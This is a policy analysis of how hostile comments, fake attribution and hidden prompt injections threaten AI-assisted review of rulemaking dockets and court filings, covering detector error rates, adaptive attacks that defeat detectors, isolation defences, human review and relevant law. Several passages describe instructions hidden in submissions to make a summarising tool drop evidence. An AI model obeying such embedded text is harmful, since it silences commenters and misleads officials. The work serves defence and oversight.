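| Number of hostile comments missed | 1 | 7 |
| Number of lawful comments flagged | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged comment is hostile | 1.9% | 11.5% |

About 98 of every 100 comments that the sensitive setting flags are lawful, even though the setting seems accurate. Lawful comments outnumber hostile ones by 5,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Hostile submissions do seem rare. Bonin reported at least 40 affected filings at the STJ after months of searching.

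How the agency handles flagged comments matters more than which setting it chooses. If it deletes them, the sensitive setting excludes 1,000 legitimate commenters to stop 19 attacks. One of those commenters might be the resident with readings from her own well, and the agency would never know it had lost her evidence. If staff read the flagged comments instead, at three minutes each, the sensitive setting takes about 51 hours of staff time and the cautious one less than six. No legitimate commenter is then excluded, and those wrongly flagged have their comments read by a person, unlike most other commenters.

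The false alarms would be unevenly spread. Comments to government are full of commands, such as "reject this rule", and a detector may flag some of them. If it flags a form letter, it will flag every copy, so all 1,000 false alarms could come from one organisation's supporters. Grouping identical letters before running the detector would let an official clear them all by reading one.

An agency can easily estimate its detector's false-alarm rate by running it on dockets from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Hardly anyone was writing instructions to AI models in public comments then, so almost every flag would be a mistake. The test would also show which kinds of commenters the detector flags most often.

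The number of attacks the detector would catch is harder to estimate because attackers can change their methods. In a small test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), detection fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none once the attacker adapted to the detector. If that happened in the example, staff would read 1,000 lawful comments and find no attacks. Making a detector more sensitive can also increase false alarms. One improvement in the same paper raised the false alarm rate on a set of harmless texts from 0.9% to 3.8%, which in this docket would mean about 3,800 flagged citizens instead of 900.

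Other recent tests also found that defences are weaker against attackers who adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model protected by various defences. Letting the attacker adapt raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8%. The strongest models resist more attacks but are still vulnerable. In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported that the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

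These figures are probably too pessimistic for a docket, where a commenter usually gets one attempt, but they are a good reason to test a detector against people who are trying to beat it. The Council makes a similar point about audits, warning that very short tests can create a false sense of security.

### Limiting what a model can access or do

Some designs assume that a few injections will succeed and try to limit the damage. *CARI* (2026) summarises several. CaMeL keeps the sequence of steps in a task separate from the data, so text in a document shouldn't be able to add a step. FIDES attaches security labels to data and enforces rules about where it may go. Progent controls which tools an AI agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate compartments.

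These ideas suit a records office, which could let the model search only the files a request covers and give it no way to send anything out.

Permission limits help much less with a consultation, because the tool takes hardly any actions. It reads comments and writes about them, and the harm comes from what it writes. No permission setting can let a model summarise comments while stopping it from playing down an argument.

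An agency can, however, limit the influence of any one comment by giving the model each comment in a separate prompt and leaving the counting to ordinary software, as in the experiment on consensus statements. But somebody still has to combine the results, and a tool that looks for common themes must process many comments together at some point.

A more ambitious defence builds the separation between instructions and data into the model. StruQ gives the model a channel for each and trains it to follow only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes this as conceptually strong but hard to use with commercial models, because it requires retraining. An agency that rents a closed model has to rely on the supplier to do that retraining, but it can at least set conditions when it buys. The Council recommends that new contracts require safe extraction, output filters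 and logs.

### Conditions for useful human review

All these designs rely on a person to catch what the software missed. Rodrigo Badaró, the Council member who wrote the opinion approving the note, argued that judges and staff need technical means to spot, isolate and document manipulation, because declaring that a human makes the decision isn't enough. The Council adds that people without training, or with too many cases, may review in name only.

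Volume is the hardest of these problems. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court expecting to use AI for the court's "absurd" volume of repetitive work. He says he has always insisted that his team check everything. That is the right rule, but it is hard to follow under time pressure, as the hurried checks of Consult's themes suggest.

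STJ held 32 training classes on its AI system for judges' offices in May and June, according to the minutes of an August meeting, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026). The minutes also record that the court was using new machines to analyse prompt injection. They don't record whether the classes covered manipulated output.

A reviewer also needs the original submission, because page references help her check the statements in a summary but don't show her what it leaves out. She could read the original and mark the important points before she sees the AI's summary. This takes longer than approving a finished summary, so an agency could reserve it for a sample of submissions and for those that could decide the outcome.

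Random samples are good for measuring ordinary accuracy but poor at finding attacks. In the docket with 20 hostile comments, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them only about one time in ten. Staff therefore need to read the flagged comments as well. They could also rerun the tool without the hostile comments and see whether the themes change. If they don't, the hostile comments probably did little harm and the agency can proceed. The Council's logs make this possible because they record which model, prompt and settings produced the first result.

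An office can also test its reviewers. It could put 20 deliberately faulty summaries into their queue, keep the summaries out of the official record, and count how many the reviewers correct. The review is a real safeguard if they correct 18, but mostly a formality if they correct two.

The Council groups its measures into three levels, which courts adopt in order. The first covers human supervision, logs and basic output controls, the second covers safe extraction and the separation of suspicious text, and the third covers tests with adaptive attacks. A court could therefore complete the first level while its software still passed white text to the model, and its reviewers would get no warning. Since the Council itself says that security should begin with how the system extracts documents, it would make more sense to move safe extraction to the first level.

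Outsiders can do little to check whether any of this happens. Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, although the courts' systems must log its use automatically (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). Council data show that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI (Motta, 2026, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*). The woman suing the bank would probably never learn that a model had summarised her case, so she would have no reason to ask who checked the summary.

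## Identity checks and penalties

Filtering out hidden text and commands doesn't detect false names, such as those on the 300 garage owners' letters. To detect those, an agency has to check who sent the letters.

### What each check proves

An agency that doubts a comment can ask whether a person sent it, whether that person is the one named on it, and whether the named person agreed to the text. The answers can differ for the same comment. The lead generators in the net neutrality docket used the names of real people who had not agreed to the comments. The 19-year-old who sent 7.7 million comments made up the names on them, so the agency had no real person to contact. A woman who types and submits her father's letter with his approval isn't the person named on it, but the comment is honest.

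| Check | Is there a person? | Is it the named person? | Did that person agree to the text? | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that a user is human | Probably | No evidence | No evidence | Some disabled people |
| Limit on automated submission | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Groups delivering many real comments |
| Email confirmation | Someone or something controls the address | Weak evidence | Only if the message shows the text and the address is really theirs | People without email |
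| Contacting a sample | Yes, if they reply | Usually | Yes, if they reply | Mostly staff |
| Verified identity | Yes | Yes | Only if they submit it themselves | People without documents or with reason to fear exposure |

The human test on Regulations.gov is reCAPTCHA, which combines a box to tick with software that analyses how the visitor behaves on the page. One person can tick the box many times under different names. Passing the test is also weaker evidence that a visitor is human now that AI agents can operate a browser. GSA says it tested reCAPTCHA with assistive technology before adopting it, but the Brennan Center cites a study that found it still creates obstacles for people with visual impairments.

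Nextgov's *GSA Wants More Ideas To Stop Fake Commenters From Flooding Rulemaking Process* (2020) quotes a speaker at a GSA meeting that year who proposed having software score each submission from one to ten, using clues such as click speed. Only suspect submissions would then face a phone call, a second login step or a reCAPTCHA. He expected almost no disruption for legitimate users. The amount of disruption would depend on the false-alarm rate, as it does with injection detectors. Someone who navigates with a screen reader may well have unusual click patterns and could be flagged by mistake.

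Limits on automated submission only slow a sender down. GSA's terms for bulk comments allow 500 an hour. At that rate, submitting 22 million comments through one account, as many as in 2017, would take about five years. But an honest group submitting comments from 300,000 supporters would need 25 days, most of a 30-day comment period.

Email confirmation shows that someone can open an inbox, which may not belong to the person named. It works much better when the message contains the full comment, because if a campaign has used someone's real address, that person can then object. The automatic receipts in New Mexico exposed such comments this way.

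Contacting a sample of named commenters is the only one of these checks that involves asking people directly about the text. It can provide an estimate of how many comments are false, but it can't show that a comment outside the sample is genuine. California's South Coast air district first narrowed its search using the emails' language patterns and sending records, according to Planning Magazine, so its sample wasn't designed to represent all 20,000 emails.

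Requiring a verified identity, such as a login tied to an official document, would stop one person from inventing thousands of commenters. It would not stop prompt injection by people who file under their own names, as the Connecticut litigant and the Brazilian lawyers all did.

### Changes to US comment systems since 2017

The FCC's system was easy to flood partly because of how the agency interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law behind notice and comment. Participants at the 2023 meeting summarised by the GW Regulatory Studies Center said the FCC prioritised displaying comments immediately, accepted even apparent spam, and was reluctant to test whether commenters were human. Outside groups also pushed hard for bulk submission. Other agencies interpreted the same law differently, so it did not require such an open system.

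The FCC was slow to change its comment system. In July 2018 its chairman, Ajit Pai, told two senators that he had asked Congress for permission to spend FCC funds on rebuilding it. The proposed changes included a test to check that commenters were human (Washington Examiner, *FCC to overhaul electronic commenting system after millions of fake, fraudulent submissions*). Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel wanted either such a test or a second login step, but said the budget had no money for them (ABA Journal, *What is the FCC going to do about millions of bot comments*). In April 2022, nearly five years after the flood of fake comments, the FCC announced an upgrade that added reCAPTCHA (Benton Institute, *FCC's Electronic Comment Filing System Undergoes Initial Upgrades*, 2022).

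The Regulations.gov API, which lets other organisations' software exchange data with the site, stopped working for some users in January 2018, and the site then changed its access policy (Sunlight Foundation, *In the wake of fraudulent comments, Regulations.gov revises API policy*, 2018). GSA (2021) announced a new version of the site with reCAPTCHA and a bulk channel for organisations whose identity it had verified, though people could still comment anonymously.

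To use the bulk channel, an organisation had to supply details such as its address and tax number. It also had to certify that it had gathered the comments lawfully and that, to the best of its knowledge, they came from real people. GSA could cut off any organisation that broke the terms. None of this proved that individual commenters had agreed to anything, and a lead generator willing to deceive its client might also have deceived GSA. But if someone complained about a false comment, GSA could trace it to the organisation that sent it.

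GSA closed the channel in 2025. That September, a coalition asked the agency to reopen it, according to the American Governance Institute's *GSA Urged to Restore Public Comment Submission API* (2025). Bonterra (2026), which sells advocacy campaign software, told customers in February that supporters would now have to copy the prepared text, follow a link to Regulations.gov, and paste and submit it themselves.

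This gives better evidence of agreement, because a supporter who pastes a letter has at least seen it. But it is harder to tell who organised the campaign, since the letters now arrive one by one without a verified sender. It also makes honest participation harder, and some supporters will presumably give up at the extra step.

Participants at the 2023 meeting said that Regulations.gov had not had the FCC's problems since 2017. The new checks may be part of the reason, but few rules attract as much attention as net neutrality, and a careful fraud could have gone unnoticed. Marcum and Paine count 129 agencies that don't take part in Regulations.gov, and some of these, including the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, run their own comment sites.

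Revesz (2024), in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*, wrote that the White House regulatory office was working with GSA on further checks on senders and had set up an informal group of agency staff to share advice on problems such as false attribution. He also described a tool that had reduced 300,000 comments on one rule to 30,000 distinct ones.

### The Administrative Conference's advice

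The Administrative Conference's 2021 recommendation was mainly about managing comments, with tools such as reCAPTCHA and duplicate removal, and encouraged agencies to be open about how they handle suspect comments. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that the Conference also told agencies to welcome a single comment with many signatures instead of many identical letters. This saves work for everyone, but the agency then relies on the organiser's word that the signatures are real.

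The Conference returned to the subject in April 2026, when it sought consultants for a project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI (Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026)). In October it asked the public to submit views by 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026). The project description doesn't mention fraud or prompt injection, but it is broad enough to cover both. The full Conference would consider the results in December 2027 or June 2028, when the tools agencies use will probably have changed a good deal.

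### How much checking is justified

Officials can't replace identity checks with careful reading. The Brennan Center describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by people and half by GPT-3, an early language model that writes far worse than current ones. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds equally often, and on three others they answered GPT-3's emails only about 2% less often. A reply doesn't prove that a legislator believed a person wrote the email, but if many had recognised the AI's emails, the gap should have been larger.

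The Brennan Center wants public bodies to verify that senders are human, while collecting as little data as possible, deleting it regularly and offering disabled people alternatives. It also recommends public hearings and surveys of known users of a service, which are much harder to fake.

The South Coast district has considered requiring human verification for every submission. That would somewhat hinder automated emails, but the main complaint was about false names, which a human test doesn't address. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley professor who runs a community engagement firm, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies ask for a ZIP code or a question about the commenter's stake in the issue. This places little burden on the public, but lead generators already have people's addresses. His other idea, to validate people first and then let them comment anonymously, is more promising if commenters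 trust the agency to keep their names secret.

One legal argument against strict identity checks is that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require commenters to prove who they are. The Act gives any interested person or organisation the right to comment, as the GSA official Huth (2021) explains in *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act*. The US Supreme Court also struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. But in 2010 it held that states may generally disclose the names of people who sign referendum petitions, so anonymity isn't an absolute right in dealings with government.

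Anonymity also has practical value. A mechanic at one of the garages may know that the solvent is making his colleagues ill but be unwilling to say so where his employer can read it. On Regulations.gov, each agency decides whether to publish commenters' names, towns and ZIP codes, and can change that decision at any time. According to the Benton Institute, Congress's auditors found that unclear practices about identity information may discourage people from taking part. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who campaigned against the South Coast emails, fears that new safeguards will also discourage people.

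Comments on US rules aren't votes, so verifying every commenter would cost a lot and improve the decision only slightly. The FCC said in 2019 that a filer's identity is "generally not critical to our analysis", though it can matter when a comment relies on expertise (Next TV's *FCC*). It makes more sense to verify the names that officials rely on. In New Mexico, staff could have phoned every official and local government named on the 22 comments that came from one computer in an afternoon or two. A consultation that ranks themes by how many people raise them has a better reason to check everybody.

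### Courts have more power than agencies

A court knows who filed a document and controls something the filer wants. The judge can fine filers, restrict how they file, dismiss their cases, or report lawyers to the bar. In the United States, judges can do much of this under their inherent authority, without a law about AI.

An agency has no comparable power over someone who comments on a rule, because the commenter has no case to dismiss. It can mark the comment as unverified, leave it out of a count, cut off an organisation's bulk access or refer the matter to prosecutors. Agencies have more leverage when the sender has applied for a permit or a contract. GAO, for example, dismissed a company's bid protests over false citations.

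Ignoring a fraudulent comment carries some risk, because a comment under a false name may still raise a point the agency has to answer. The Brennan Center wants the law changed so that agencies may disregard comments and records requests that bots have fraudulently submitted. Until then, the safest course is to answer the argument regardless of the name on the comment. That doesn't work for personal evidence, such as readings from a well, because the readings are worthless if the well's owner doesn't exist.

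### Laws and settlements on fraudulent comments

The Regulatory Review notes that false attribution may raise issues under several civil and criminal statutes. The main federal law on false statements carries up to five years in prison for knowingly and wilfully lying to an agency about something material, meaning capable of influencing its decision. A defendant could argue that a false name isn't material, citing the FCC's view that identity is generally not critical. That defence would be weaker for someone who posed as a city council. The law exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in a court case, which is one reason courts rely on their own powers.

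Impersonation laws are better suited to submissions made under stolen names. New York, for example, makes it a crime to impersonate someone online in order to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud another person. Such laws are of little use against invented names, because no real person is being impersonated.

The best-known penalties came from New York's attorney general, who can act against businesses that repeatedly commit fraud and so didn't need a law about public comments. In 2021 the lead generators Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence agreed to pay a total of about $4.4 million and to change how they run advocacy campaigns. In 2023 other companies agreed to pay $615,000, part of it to authorities outside New York. Together these penalties came to about $5 million, compared with the $4.2 million the broadband industry spent on its campaign. But the contractors, not the sponsors,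 paid the penalties, partly for work on other campaigns. Because the companies settled, no court decided how the law applies to fake comments.

Legislators have concentrated on automated comments. In 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which would have required agencies to check whether a human had submitted an electronic comment, but the bill did not become law. Other legislation on AI in rulemaking was pending in May 2026, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen.

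California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026. The bill would let public bodies ignore AI-generated feedback and clarify that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's open meeting and public records laws. Cabaldon worries that AI removes the effort that used to show how much people cared. The bill would be hard to apply to the South Coast emails, because the platform denies using AI to write them and they carried people's names. Officials would also need a reliable way to recognise AI text, and OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. A rule against using people's names without their consent would address the harm more directly.

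### Hidden instructions in a docket are legally untested

None of the known rulings on prompt injection concerns a rulemaking docket, so it is unclear which law, if any, the solvent's maker would break by hiding its line about the cancer evidence. A law on false statements doesn't fit the line well, because the line is a command and can't be true or false. But that law also covers hiding a material fact by a trick. A prosecutor could argue that the company tried to hide the cancer evidence from officials, and the company would reply that the evidence was in the public docket all along.

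The federal computer crime law is also hard to apply. Part of it punishes access without permission, but the agency invited the public to upload files. The law also bans exceeding one's permission, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this covers only parts of a computer that are off limits to the user. Another part punishes anyone who knowingly sends information or a command and intentionally causes "damage", which includes impairing the integrity of data. A summary that leaves out the cancer evidence might count as damage, although every file the agency received would still be intact.

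The Connecticut ruling offers limited help because it relied on the duty to be honest with a court and on the other side's right to see what the judge sees. Someone who comments on a rule has no opposing party and does not owe the agency the special duties that a litigant owes a court. Punishing commenters for what they write would also raise free speech objections, especially if the instruction was visible.

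Agencies could state on the comment form that they will ignore text a reader can't see, except for image descriptions and the ordinary text layers in scanned documents. They could then remove a hidden instruction without proving what the sender intended, and everyone would have had notice of the rule.

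## Whether AI reading satisfies the duty to consider comments

US law requires an agency to consider the comments it receives, although it can announce that it will ignore hidden text in them. If a tool loses an important comment, the agency may break the law without anyone there realising it.

### The duty to consider and respond

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires an agency to state the basis and purpose of its final rule "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". It does not explicitly require the agency to answer commenters.

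Courts added the duty to respond to comments. According to Levin's *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025), they treated it for decades as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. Then in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described it as a requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act itself, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Levin calls this a dictum, a remark the Court didn't need to decide the case, but appeals courts have since relied on it without hesitation. He also points out that an agency could consider a comment without answering it, but that a duty to answer helps ensure the agency does consider it. This worked well when somebody had to think about a comment to write the answer, but a model can now write the answer without anyone having thought about the comment.

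The duty to respond does not cover every comment. The National Law Review quotes a 1973 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to rules, said a comment must first cross "a threshold requirement of materiality".

Above that threshold, one unanswered point can stop a rule, as happened in the Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). EPA had designed a single air pollution plan for more than 20 states and chosen controls that would be cost-effective if all of them took part. Commenters warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. EPA issued the plan without a reasoned answer, and court orders eventually kept it from applying to 12 states. The Court voted five to four to block enforcement against the challengers while their case continued, because they would probably win. EPA pointed to a clause that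 kept the plan in force for the remaining states, but the majority held that this did not address the concern.

British law has no general equivalent of the American statute. But once a public body consults, courts expect it to do so while its plans can still change, give people enough information and time, and conscientiously take their responses into account. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these requirements, known as the Gunning principles, in 2014. Public bodies have no general duty to answer each significant point in writing, so a lost response leaves less evidence than in the United States. Ministers may rely on officials' summaries, but a summary must include everything the law requires the minister to consider.

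### Does a person have to read the comments?

The case against AI reading is based on an agency's duty to consider significant comments. If officials see only what a tool passes on, and the tool drops or distorts a significant comment because of manipulation or error, the agency never considers that comment and has no reason to suspect a problem.

The Act doesn't specify who or what must consider comments. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida argues that Congress wrote it for people, who improve their ideas by explaining them to others who disagree. She imagines a housing department that uses AI to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write the final notice, which one person then reviews. The public might get fuller and more individual replies than ever, but possibly nobody at the department would have read even the best comments in full.

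Aida acknowledges that human officials also become attached to their proposals. But an employee who has to write a rebuttal may develop doubts while writing it, whereas a model told to reject every criticism will probably reject them all. She accepts that agencies may experiment heavily with AI, provided people stay involved throughout and don't only review the last draft.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, see less of a legal barrier. Nothing in the Act forbids agencies from using software to gather and synthesise information, and agencies often hire contractors to read and summarise comments. On this view, AI mainly changes the speed and scale. Coglianese, quoted in Government Executive, made a similar comparison, saying that current tools do the contractors' old sorting work "so quickly and rather effectively".

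The comparison with contractors shows that the officials who decide don't have to read every comment themselves, but it doesn't show that every summary is good enough. In *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1984), the D.C. Circuit warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. That warning already covers summaries by people, so a court could apply it to AI without inventing a new rule. Contractors also aren't a perfectly safe precedent, because Dooling and Potter argue in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying on them can itself put an agency in breach of the Act. And a contractor who finds an instruction in a letter knows that it didn't come from the agency, which an AI system may not recognize.

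### How much officials see

Whether officials see only the tool's output varies by agency. EPA says that human supervision is required throughout comment processing. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis concede that such supervision would change their analysis, which mainly concerns agencies that rubber-stamp a model's output.

Their example of rubber-stamping is a DOGE proposal that allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. At that rate, one person would review 500,000 comments in under an hour and a half. They argue that this might well breach the Act, but call their analysis provisional and note that the proposal may prove unrealistic.

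Officials can nearly always open the original comments, but this addresses the concern about AI reading only if they do so often enough to catch what the tool missed. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher proposes that agencies avoid using a model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work, which may rule out comment analysis. He also suggests giving the model the same question several times, because differences between the answers reveal uncertainty. That should catch some random omissions, but an instruction hidden in a comment is present on every run, so if it works reliably, the summaries will all be wrong in the same way.

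### When a lost comment breaks the law

Models can omit or distort what they read, and experiments show that injections can make them do so. But no case has been confirmed in a rulemaking docket, and people make mistakes too. The British policy advisers who tested Consult often disagreed with each other about themes. A court that accepts imperfect human summaries is unlikely to require software to produce perfect ones.

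The D.C. Circuit's warning also applies only to summaries that are "severely skewed", and a summary that loses one comment out of 10,000 probably isn't. The duty to respond is stricter because it applies to each significant point. Losing a letter does no legal harm if ten other people made the same point and the agency answered them. But if the letter contained the only measurements of their kind, the agency may have left a significant point unanswered.

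The argument therefore works best for important evidence that only one commenter supplied. Not knowing about that evidence would not excuse the agency, since a court asks whether the agency answered the point, even if no one ignored it on purpose.

### A lost survey of garage costs

Suppose the agency proposes the solvent ban again, but this time a company that sells the substitute and wants the ban hides an instruction in its comment that makes the tool leave out cost objections. An association of garages submits a survey showing that the substitute requires new ventilation, so switching costs $9,000 per garage, not the $1,500 the agency assumed. The tool processes both comments in one batch, and the summary omits the survey. The final rule keeps the $1,500 estimate and never mentions ventilation.

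For 40,000 garages, the total cost is $60 million by the agency's estimate and $360 million by the survey's. If the agency values the health benefits at $200 million, costs exceed benefits only under the survey's estimate, so it would be hard to call the survey immaterial.

The association can sue with two public documents, its own comment and the final rule. It doesn't have to know about the injection, or even that the agency used AI. It would have a strong case unless the agency had answered the point elsewhere or the law barred it from considering costs. The court would probably send the rule back. The agency could then read the survey, explain why the health benefits still justify the ban, and issue the same rule, in which case the injection would only have delayed the ban the seller wanted.

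The association's case is weaker if the summary reduces the survey to "some garages are worried about costs" and the agency replies in the final rule that it considered these worries and stands by its estimate. The association could cite *Ohio v. EPA* and argue that this sidesteps the evidence on ventilation. That is a good argument, but the agency has given a written response that a judge could defer to.

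A challenge is hardest to win when the tool drafts a competent paragraph about ventilation and no official ever reads the survey. By Aida's standard, the agency hasn't really engaged with the comment. Jones and Ünel think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the final rule looks reasoned and responsive, except perhaps when something outside the rule raises suspicion. Both views can be right, because an agency can breach its duty without a court ever discovering it.

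### What a challenger could prove

The association would need evidence from inside the agency to show that nobody considered the survey. Under the presumption of regularity, courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of its process, its reasons and the record it relied on. A challenger usually needs strong evidence of bad faith before a court will allow questions about what officials were thinking. Kranz (2025) reports in *When Government Gets It Right* that the presumption has come under scrutiny as courts question some of the federal government's explanations.

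The association could search the docket's attachments for hidden text, as reporters did with the Connecticut filings. Finding the seller's instruction would prove an attempt to manipulate the agency's tool, but not that the attempt worked. The association could also run the comments through a similar model, but without the agency's prompt and settings, the result would be weak evidence of what happened inside the agency.

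The tool's logs would be much better evidence, but courts have not settled whether they belong in the record for judicial review. The agency could argue that the AI's summary is like an internal staff memo. The D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that an agency's internal deliberations are generally irrelevant to this kind of review unless there is bad faith or improper behaviour, so the agency can leave them out of the record.

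The association could best reply that an agency using a computer model to support a rule must explain the model's assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis argue that this also applies to language models, so an agency should explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. But the older cases are mostly about models that produced evidence for a rule, such as forecasts, and a tool that sorts letters by subject doesn't produce evidence. There is a stronger case for including in the record a summary that officials read in place of the comments, since it is arguably what they considered.

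The logs might also reveal a biased prompt, such as Aida's example of an agency telling a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A challenger could cite such an instruction as evidence that the agency had made up its mind, although Ascher and Lewis know of no case that has met the existing test for an "unalterably closed mind".

### Disclosure of AI use

Challengers seldom know that there are logs to ask for. Rodriguez (2025) reports in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* that lawyers find it hard to learn why, how and when environmental agencies use AI. In a paper excerpted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Ohio State University law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI text can go undetected, so potential challengers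 lack the facts they need to sue. She is mainly concerned with AI that writes rules, but tools that read comments are at least as hard for outsiders to detect.

The critics agree that agencies should disclose more but differ on how much. Aida wants agencies to disclose when they use AI for notice and comment, and perhaps also the prompts and models. Jones and Ünel would ideally let the public comment on the choice of model and the agency's safeguards. Coglianese told Chemnick that the need for transparency and public input grows as AI gets closer to major policy decisions and does more to decide or inform them. By that standard, an agency would need to explain much more about a tool that selects which arguments officials see than about one that removes duplicates.

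Public Citizen takes the strictest position. Skerry writes that the group opposes agencies' use of AI at any stage of rulemaking, but that agencies that do use it must comply with the Act. The group wants agencies to disclose which AI they use, when and how, and to have people verify the results.

Current law may not require all of this. Ascher bases his case for disclosure on rulings that require agencies to disclose the important facts and data behind a proposed rule, but he doubts that they cover every use of AI. Those rulings could also lose support. Levin notes that Brett Kavanaugh, before he joined the Supreme Court, dissented from one such ruling because he thought it misread the Act.

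Asking about AI in a comment, as Ascher advises, may still have some legal force. If the comment makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure, the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did this in a comment on a proposed rule about the status of some civil servants.

An essay on Notice & Comment argues that the rules for buying commercial AI systems make it hard for agencies and courts to learn how a supplier trained a model. This is less of a problem for comment analysis, because a challenger would learn more about a missing comment from the prompt, the output and the staff's checks than from the training data. The agency could save all three itself.

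Publishing the exact prompt while comments are still coming in could help someone write text that manipulates the tool. An agency could avoid this by announcing at the start that it will use AI, then releasing the prompt and summaries after the deadline.

### Lawsuits so far

None of this commentary cites a court decision on whether AI reading satisfies the duty to consider comments. The closest cases concern grants. The 2026 ruling against the health department over its grant documents was about false citations. A separate lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that in 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, Government Executive reports. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could just as easily have a tool discard comments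 that mention race or gender. That would be deliberate exclusion by the agency, not manipulation by a commenter, but the lawsuit shows that litigation can reveal an agency's prompts.

Former federal officials expect more cases, and they told Bloomberg in August 2026 that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to the excerpt in SEJ. The Environmental Protection Network says Betsy Southerland, a former director of science and technology in EPA's Office of Water, was one of the people interviewed.

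The same article quotes a computing expert who thinks it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, made a similar point at a panel in July and said that such a "black box" could be a problem for a court reviewing an agency's reasoning. The objection is stronger when AI helps choose a policy than when it summarises a letter, because anyone can compare a summary with the letter without knowing how the model works.

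Errors in AI reading may already have reached a court, even though no court has ruled on AI reading. If a tool had lost the garages' survey, their lawsuit would look like any other case about an unanswered comment, and the judge and the agency's own lawyers might never learn why the agency hadn't responded.

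## What hostile submissions do to democratic legitimacy

If an agency's software loses a garage owner's evidence, she has lost something even if no court ever finds out. What that is depends on why the public gets to comment. One reason is that people know things officials don't, so decisions should draw on their knowledge. Another is that everyone who speaks deserves equal consideration, meaning that a point gets the same attention whoever makes it. A third is that people may accept a rule they dislike if they believe the process was fair. "Legitimacy" can refer to any of these, and a manipulation can damage one without damaging the others.

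Content poisoning mainly damages the information a decision is based on. The solvent maker's invented fire tests don't stop anyone else from being heard, though the government now has to weigh real data against them.

Prompt injection is more of a threat to equal consideration, because it gives one sender some control over how the tool treats other people's comments. It also makes the decision worse when it causes the tool to drop a comment containing something nobody else knew.

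False attribution uses a person's name without her consent, possibly to argue against her views. One response from people who found their names on fake net neutrality comments was "We feel robbed of our rights." False attribution also misleads officials about who is speaking, which can matter. In The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021), Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives the example of a comment on disability access from someone with a prosthetic leg.

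Sending many submissions can make one sender look like thousands of people, which is unfair to everyone who wrote once. It can also lead to worse decisions if officials pay attention to the number of submissions.

Public confidence is a flawed measure of the harm hostile submissions do to democratic legitimacy, because manipulation can't lower confidence until it is exposed. Confidence in the process is worth protecting only if the process deserves it, since an agency that cared only about confidence would have a reason to keep quiet about a hidden instruction in its docket.

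### Whether numbers matter

Scholars who think large numbers of fake comments do little harm start from the principle that comments are not votes. If an agency reads comments for their arguments, 20,000 fake letters about fire add one argument about fire and some sorting work for the agency. In *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs*, Herz (2021) asks what even genuine mass comments add if agencies don't count them and the comments say little beyond a strong preference.

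*Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2012) defends this position most fully. It sorts people's preferences into four kinds by how much information and thought went into them. A spontaneous preference is a quick reaction. In a 2011 survey, for example, 81% of respondents knew little or nothing about the health insurance exchanges in a new law, yet more than half said they had little or no confidence that government could run them. A group-framed preference relies on what an organisation has told its supporters, and mass comment campaigns typically produce this kind. An informed preference comes from considering accurate facts and arguments on both sides. An adaptive preference is an informed one that also takes account of what is achievable.

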